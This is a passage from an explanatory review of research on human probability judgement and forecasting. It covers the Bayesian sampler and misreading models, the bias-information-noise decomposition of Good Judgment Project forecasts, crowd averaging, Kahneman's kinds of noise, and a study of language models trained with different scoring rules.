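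The second test, with 66 students, was less clear. The model predicts that the four-part sum and another sum will each average zero, but they averaged −3.90 and 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got −0.01. Taken separately, though, each average is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the answers as independent. A later version of the model allows for this by assuming that people misread combinations of events more often than single events.

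Costello and Watts also estimated d for each student from sums that should equal d or 2d. Students with a higher d committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weaker support than it seems, because anyone who overrates combinations for any reason will get a higher d and commit the fallacy more often.

### A cautious reading of a small sample

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give a different reason for the pull towards one half. It is the account that Sundh and colleagues later adopted: people recall a few cases correctly, then hedge because the sample is small. Someone who has seen one throw at a coconut, and saw it hit, shouldn't conclude that throws always hit. If S of the N cases are successes, the person reports

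(S + β)/(N + 2β),

as if they had seen β extra successes and β extra failures. These extra cases represent the person's prior, a beta distribution over possible frequencies. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.

The average estimate follows the same formula as in the misreading model, with

d = β/(N + 2β).

With eight cases and β = 1, d is 0.1, and a true share of 0.8 again gives an average answer of 0.74. But here the cautious adjustment improves most estimates. With five cases and a true share of 0.8, it reduces the typical error from 0.18 to 0.15. It makes estimates of very rare events worse, and it makes people's answers incoherent even on average. Zhu and colleagues think this trade-off is reasonable, since people who draw a new sample for every question would rarely be coherent anyway.

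Conditional probabilities can show which model is right, unlike the identities of Costello and Watts, for which both models predict the same averages. In the misreading model, a person who judges how often frosty days are icy can misread both the frost and the ice. In the sampler model, the person imagines frosty days and checks only for ice. Suppose 20 percent of days are frosty, half of those are icy, and no other days are icy. With d = 0.1, the average answer for ice given frost is 0.38 in the misreading model and 0.50 in the sampler model.

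In the first of the weather experiments described earlier, Zhu and colleagues asked the 59 students about two pairs of closely linked descriptions: "icy" and "frosty", which are rare in England, and "normal" and "typical", which are common. The misreading model predicts that four identities involving conditional probabilities will average zero, while the sampler predicts positive averages for the rare pair and negative averages for the common one. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also gave the best fit to individual students' average answers in 40 cases, compared with 18 for the misreading model.

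The second weather experiment used 84 students and less closely linked events. The identities were mostly near zero, as both models predict, and the sampler fitted 52 of the 84 students better. But when Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers instead of averages and allowed larger samples, the misreading model did better in this experiment. They point out that the misreading model could match the sampler's averages exactly if people imagined only frosty days and then misread the ice. So the results are evidence against one account of how people judge conditional probabilities more than against misreading itself.

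### What the scatter shows

The variation in people's answers provides a more direct test. The original misreading model, in which people go through all their memories, implies that answers vary equally at every probability. Real answers, as we saw, vary most near 0.5, so that version can't be right. If people instead read a sample of N memories, the variance of their answers is m(1 − m)/N, where m is their average answer. In the Bayesian sampler it is

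[m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N.

The extra term appears because the sampler adjusts the answer after counting. Suppose an event never happens in someone's memory. With misreading, the person would sometimes count a success, which would raise both the average answer and its variance. In the sampler, the person always counts zero successes and answers d, so the variance is zero while the average answer is still above zero.

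This gives meaning to the negative constant α in the equation that Sundh and colleagues fitted to repeated judgements. The constant should be zero under misreading and −d(1 − d)/N under the sampler. It was reliably negative in all four of their experiments. For the future events, the slope of 0.156 implies samples of 6.4 cases, and the constant of −0.006 then implies that d is about 0.04. Typing errors and misunderstandings can't easily explain the negative constant, because they add variance, which would push it up.

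A negative constant would also appear if people remembered and repeated their extreme answers more often than their middling ones, or if the noise in log-odds were large enough. For most individuals, the constant was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the finding describes groups better than it describes any one person.

If the sampler is right, the pull matters most for rare events. With d = 0.04, people whose experience suggests a 1 percent chance will answer about 5 percent on average. Asking more people won't help, since they all make the same kind of adjustment. These figures come from quick answers by students, and an expert who can consult records doesn't need to rely on six remembered cases.

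The pull may not always be towards one half, either. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on rolls of dice in which people's estimates were biased low and varied most below 0.5. The Bayesian sampler can reproduce this pattern with a prior that gives more weight to failures than to successes, but the sources of bias in the rival models, including misreading, can't.

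When an analyst tries to recover a belief from an average answer, the direction of the correction depends on the value toward which answers are pulled. Suppose the average is 0.40 and each answer has moved a fifth of the way from the person's belief to some central value. The belief behind the average is 0.375 if that central value is 0.5, and 0.425 if it is 0.3.

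## How are bias, noise and missing information separated?

Forecasters can make errors because they consistently estimate too high or too low, react to things unrelated to the outcome, or know too little about it. A calibration curve combines the effects of all three. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates them using many forecasts and their outcomes.

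### An irrelevant coin

They begin with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 0.25. A second forecaster, who sees the first toss, should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. The second forecaster's predictions have a variance of 0.0625. This variation is useful because it tracks the outcome, and the covariance between the predictions and the outcome (coded 1 if both tosses land heads and 0 otherwise) is also 0.0625.

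Suppose the researcher shows a forecaster the first toss and a toss of some unrelated coin, and the forecaster mistakes them for the two tosses that count. This forecaster says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The variance of the predictions rises to 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcomes is still 0.0625. Satopää and colleagues count the covariance as information and the remaining 0.125 of the variance as noise.

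With these definitions, the Brier score of an unbiased forecaster is the variance of the outcomes (here 0.1875) minus information plus noise.

| What the forecaster sees | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither toss | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| The first toss and an unrelated one | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who saw the unrelated coin does worse than one who saw nothing. The error is in this forecaster's sincere belief, which is reported exactly, so there is no measurement noise in the sense of Lindley and his co-authors. Noise in the 2021 model covers any variation unrelated to the outcome, whether from faulty memory, clumsiness with numbers or a reaction to irrelevant news.

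### Two bell curves

Satopää and colleagues work on an unbounded scale, similar to log-odds, to keep bias and noise from interfering with each other. They assume that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* is above zero. Z\* is the sum of everything that affects the outcome, such as whatever helps or hurts a candidate in an election. It is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on how often such events happen.

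The forecaster can't see Z\*, but forms an impression of it, Z, which also follows a bell curve. The model then defines

- bias, μ, as the mean of Z minus the mean of Z\*
- information, γ, as the covariance of Z and Z\*, which runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything)
- noise, δ, as the variance of Z minus γ.

The forecast is

p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The forecaster treats Z as an accurate running total of the factors seen so far. The factors not yet seen have a variance of 1 − γ, and the formula gives the chance that the final total will be above zero. If γ is 0.36 and Z is 0.8, the forecast is Φ(1), or 0.84.

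That forecast is too confident if part of Z is noise. Suppose half of all such events happen, the forecaster is unbiased, and δ is also 0.36. Then an event forecast at 0.84 has only a 0.67 chance of happening. Erev and his co-authors traced this kind of overconfidence to random error. The model treats it as noise because bias here means only that forecasts are too high or too low overall.

### Forecasters who know they are noisy

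A forecaster who knew about their own noise would adjust their predictions for it. Suppose the forecaster in the coin game knows that one of the two tosses is irrelevant, but not which. The right predictions are then 0.5 after two heads, 0.25 after one and 0 after none. The variance of these predictions is 0.031, and all of it is information, so the forecaster now appears to have no noise and half as much information as before.

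In the bell-curve model, too, a forecaster who corrects for bias and noise makes forecasts with the same distribution as those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster whose information is γ²/(γ + δ). Forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, so Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. They argue that people who want a good Brier score will remove any errors they know about.

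The argument is plausible, but it changes what the estimates mean. The model measures only the noise that forecasters fail to allow for. A noisy forecaster who hedges by the right amount will look poorly informed rather than noisy.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which had randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. The top 2 percent each year became superforecasters and then worked together in elite teams. The analysis uses the forecasts people held 30 days before the outcome, on yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. "Yes" always means a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means expecting too much change.

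Each row of the table compares two groups on a shared set of 87 to 191 questions. The last column gives a 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the model and its flat prior are right.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Fall in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained, trained | 0.46, 0.45 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.91, 0.70 | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
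| Teams: untrained, trained | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.29, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.51 | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.45) |
| Untrained: individuals, teams | 0.51, 0.44 | 0.21, 0.32 | 1.07, 0.74 | 0.33 (0.16 to 0.50) |
| Trained: individuals, teams | 0.42, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.45 | 0.77, 0.54 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| Trained teams, superforecasters | 0.22, −0.09 | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.28 | 0.37 (0.21 to 0.55) |
| Untrained individuals, superforecasters | 0.36, −0.09 | 0.32, 0.60 | 1.02, 0.28 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.95) |

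Change happened on about 19 percent of the questions, but the estimates in the top row imply that untrained individuals gave it an average probability of about 38 percent. When one of them gave a change a 70 percent chance, the expected frequency was only about 25 percent, compared with about 51 percent when a superforecaster did. These figures come from the fitted model, not from counts of events.

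Working in a team improved all three components. Superforecasters had much more information and much less noise than anyone else, but they were not randomly assigned to their group. Noisy forecasters rarely qualified, and superforecasters also had better teammates, so the comparison can't separate talent from the benefit of elite teams.

Training reduced noise but left bias almost unchanged. The difference in bias was 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.04. The project had designed the training to reduce biases, but one of those biases was overconfidence, which counts as noise in the model.

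Training may simply have made people more cautious. Suppose it had taught them only to move every answer a tenth of the way towards their average answer, measured on the model's scale. The model's estimates would then be 0.45 for bias, 0.31 for information and 0.74 for noise. These values are close to the actual estimates for trained individuals, and each change is within the 95 percent interval for the effect of training. So we can't tell from the estimates whether training made people's judgements steadier or only less extreme.

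Other researchers draw the line between bias and noise differently. Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025), in *Modeling differences in compensatory and non-compensatory biases in geopolitical forecasts*, studied the effects of training in the same project. They call a bias compensatory if people underestimate in one part of the probability scale and overestimate in the opposite part, and non-compensatory if the error has the same direction everywhere. They classify overconfidence as a compensatory bias, but it is noise in the 2021 model.

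### Dividing the credit

How much each component contributed to the better scores depends on the order in which the analyst changes the components. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who knows nothing and is so noisy that their forecasts are 0 or 1 at random. For events with even odds, this forecaster's Brier score is 0.5. A treatment that removes all the noise and provides perfect information lowers the score to 0.

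If noise is removed first, the forecaster always says 0.5 and scores 0.25, and adding information then removes the remaining 0.25. If information is added first, the score doesn't change because the noise masks the information, so removing the noise accounts for the whole 0.5 reduction. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method for dividing a team's winnings. With bias included, there are six orders to average.

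The next table shows how much each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score.

| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained individuals to teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals to teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
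| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction contributed the most in every row. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more by controlling error than by interpreting news unusually well. They also estimate that eliminating noise would lower an ordinary group's Brier score by roughly 50 percent, about twice as much as eliminating bias or providing perfect information.

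The 50 percent is an average over all the orders, including those in which the forecaster already has perfect information. With the estimates for untrained individuals in the top row of the first table, removing only the noise would lower the expected score by about 38 percent. Perfect information alone would make the score slightly worse. This result comes from the assumption that forecasters are unaware of their noise, because someone who believes they know everything will give only probabilities of 0 or 1. Real people who learned that much might notice their mistakes, so the model probably understates the value of information.

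The model also fits the data imperfectly. Moving from trained individuals to trained teams lowered the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.14, or about 26 percent, but the model's three components add up to a reduction of only 18 percent. Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are another difficulty. Satopää and colleagues changed them to 0.0001 and 0.9999, which are 3.7 units from the middle of the model's scale. Using 0.01 and 0.99 instead would have put them only 2.3 units away and probably lowered the noise estimates.

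In a small experiment, the model did identify the right causes. People predicted how computer programs would play a game in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Some people saw about twice as many rounds, others saw rounds with a few moves reversed at random, and others saw rounds in which some cooperative moves appeared as betrayals but never the reverse. The model attributed the effect of the extra rounds to information, the effect of the random reversals to noise, and the effect of the false betrayals to bias. The researchers added the noise to the evidence people saw, not to how they put their beliefs into numbers.

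Older research also supports the emphasis on noise. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradition of studies that compare people's judgements with the cues available to them. These studies typically found that inconsistent use of the cues limited accuracy more than bias did.

An analyst who wants to recover an expert's underlying belief shouldn't use these estimates as measurement noise. In a rough conversion to log-odds, the noise for the untrained individuals in the top row has a standard deviation of about 2, compared with about 0.8 for the students who answered the same question repeatedly. If the untrained individuals would have varied as much as the students on repeated answers, measurement noise accounts for only about a sixth of the model's noise variance. The rest would come from the beliefs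 themselves or from differences between forecasters.

### Why averaging works

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, studied why averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy. They fitted the model to the average forecast as if it came from another forecaster, and found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

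Averaging the forecasts of untrained individuals 30 days before the outcome reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, but it also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened it by 0.02. The extra bias arises because, as with log-odds, errors that cancel out on the model's scale don't cancel out as probabilities. Suppose everyone in a large crowd has an underlying belief of 10 percent, and their noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the model's scale. The average of their answers is then 18 percent, but averaging on the model's scale and converting back gives 10 percent. In the tournament data, averaging on the model's scale reduced noise without adding much bias. Larger crowds improved the simple average only a little and didn't remove its bias towards one half.

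Averaging loses information because it treats all disagreement as noise, even when people disagree because they know different things. This loss was clearest shortly before the outcome, when attentive forecasters had picked up different pieces of news. Prediction markets reduced bias and noise and added the most information. A statistical method that pushes the average away from one half also reduced bias and noise and added information. But for superforecasters, Satopää and colleagues found no significant difference between this method and simple averaging, and they infer that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was noise.

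### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a different division popular in their 2021 book *Noise*. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise their terms for doctors who treat cancer with radiation:

- Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as one doctor always marking out larger areas for treatment than another.
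- Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, such as one type of tumour.
- Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences, such as tiredness.

Suppose one forecaster gives two floods probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The averages are 0.4 and 0.7, so the forecasters differ from them by 0.1 on one flood and 0.2 on the other. Across both floods, one forecaster is 0.15 below average and the other 0.15 above, which is level noise. The remaining differences of 0.05 are pattern noise. The squares add up:

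system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.025.

The analyst has to ask the same people again to find out how much of the pattern noise is occasion noise. Occasion noise is therefore the closest of these terms to measurement noise, though a passing mood can change what someone believes as well as how they state it.

An organisation can measure system noise without knowing the right answer to a case, by giving the same case to many employees and comparing their answers. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm where two analysts who valued the same company differed by 44 percent on average. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak recounts that executives at an insurer expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by about 55 percent.

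The test works less well for forecasts, because people may disagree for good reasons. If one forecaster has seen a reliable poll and another hasn't, the test counts their disagreement as noise, while the 2021 model can count it as information. If a whole panel believes the same false report, the test detects no noise, but the model does. The model estimates a single bias for each group, so if one person habitually gives higher probabilities than everyone else, it counts that habit as noise.

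Sundh, Millroth and colleagues object to defining noise as unwanted variation. They argue that whether people want the variation depends on their purpose, and that it matters more whether the variation can reveal how a judgement came about. For example, the scatter in the repeated weather judgements helped researchers choose between theories of how people estimate probabilities.

### Two models with the same score

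Researchers can study noise in language models without the problem of memory, because they can ask a model the same question several times and have it start afresh each time. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each version with a different proper scoring rule. They then asked each version 965 new questions, five times each.

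One version was trained on the Brier score and the other on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. They were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. But according to the 2021 model, the version trained on the Brier score had gained more information, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had become less noisy.

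These differences remained when the researchers used the median of each version's five answers. Taking the median removes much of the variation from one answer to the next, which suggests that this variation wasn't the only source of noise. The differences also remained when the researchers retrained these two versions with three different random starting points. But all the versions came from one language model and learned from one set of questions, so other models may respond differently to the same scoring rules.
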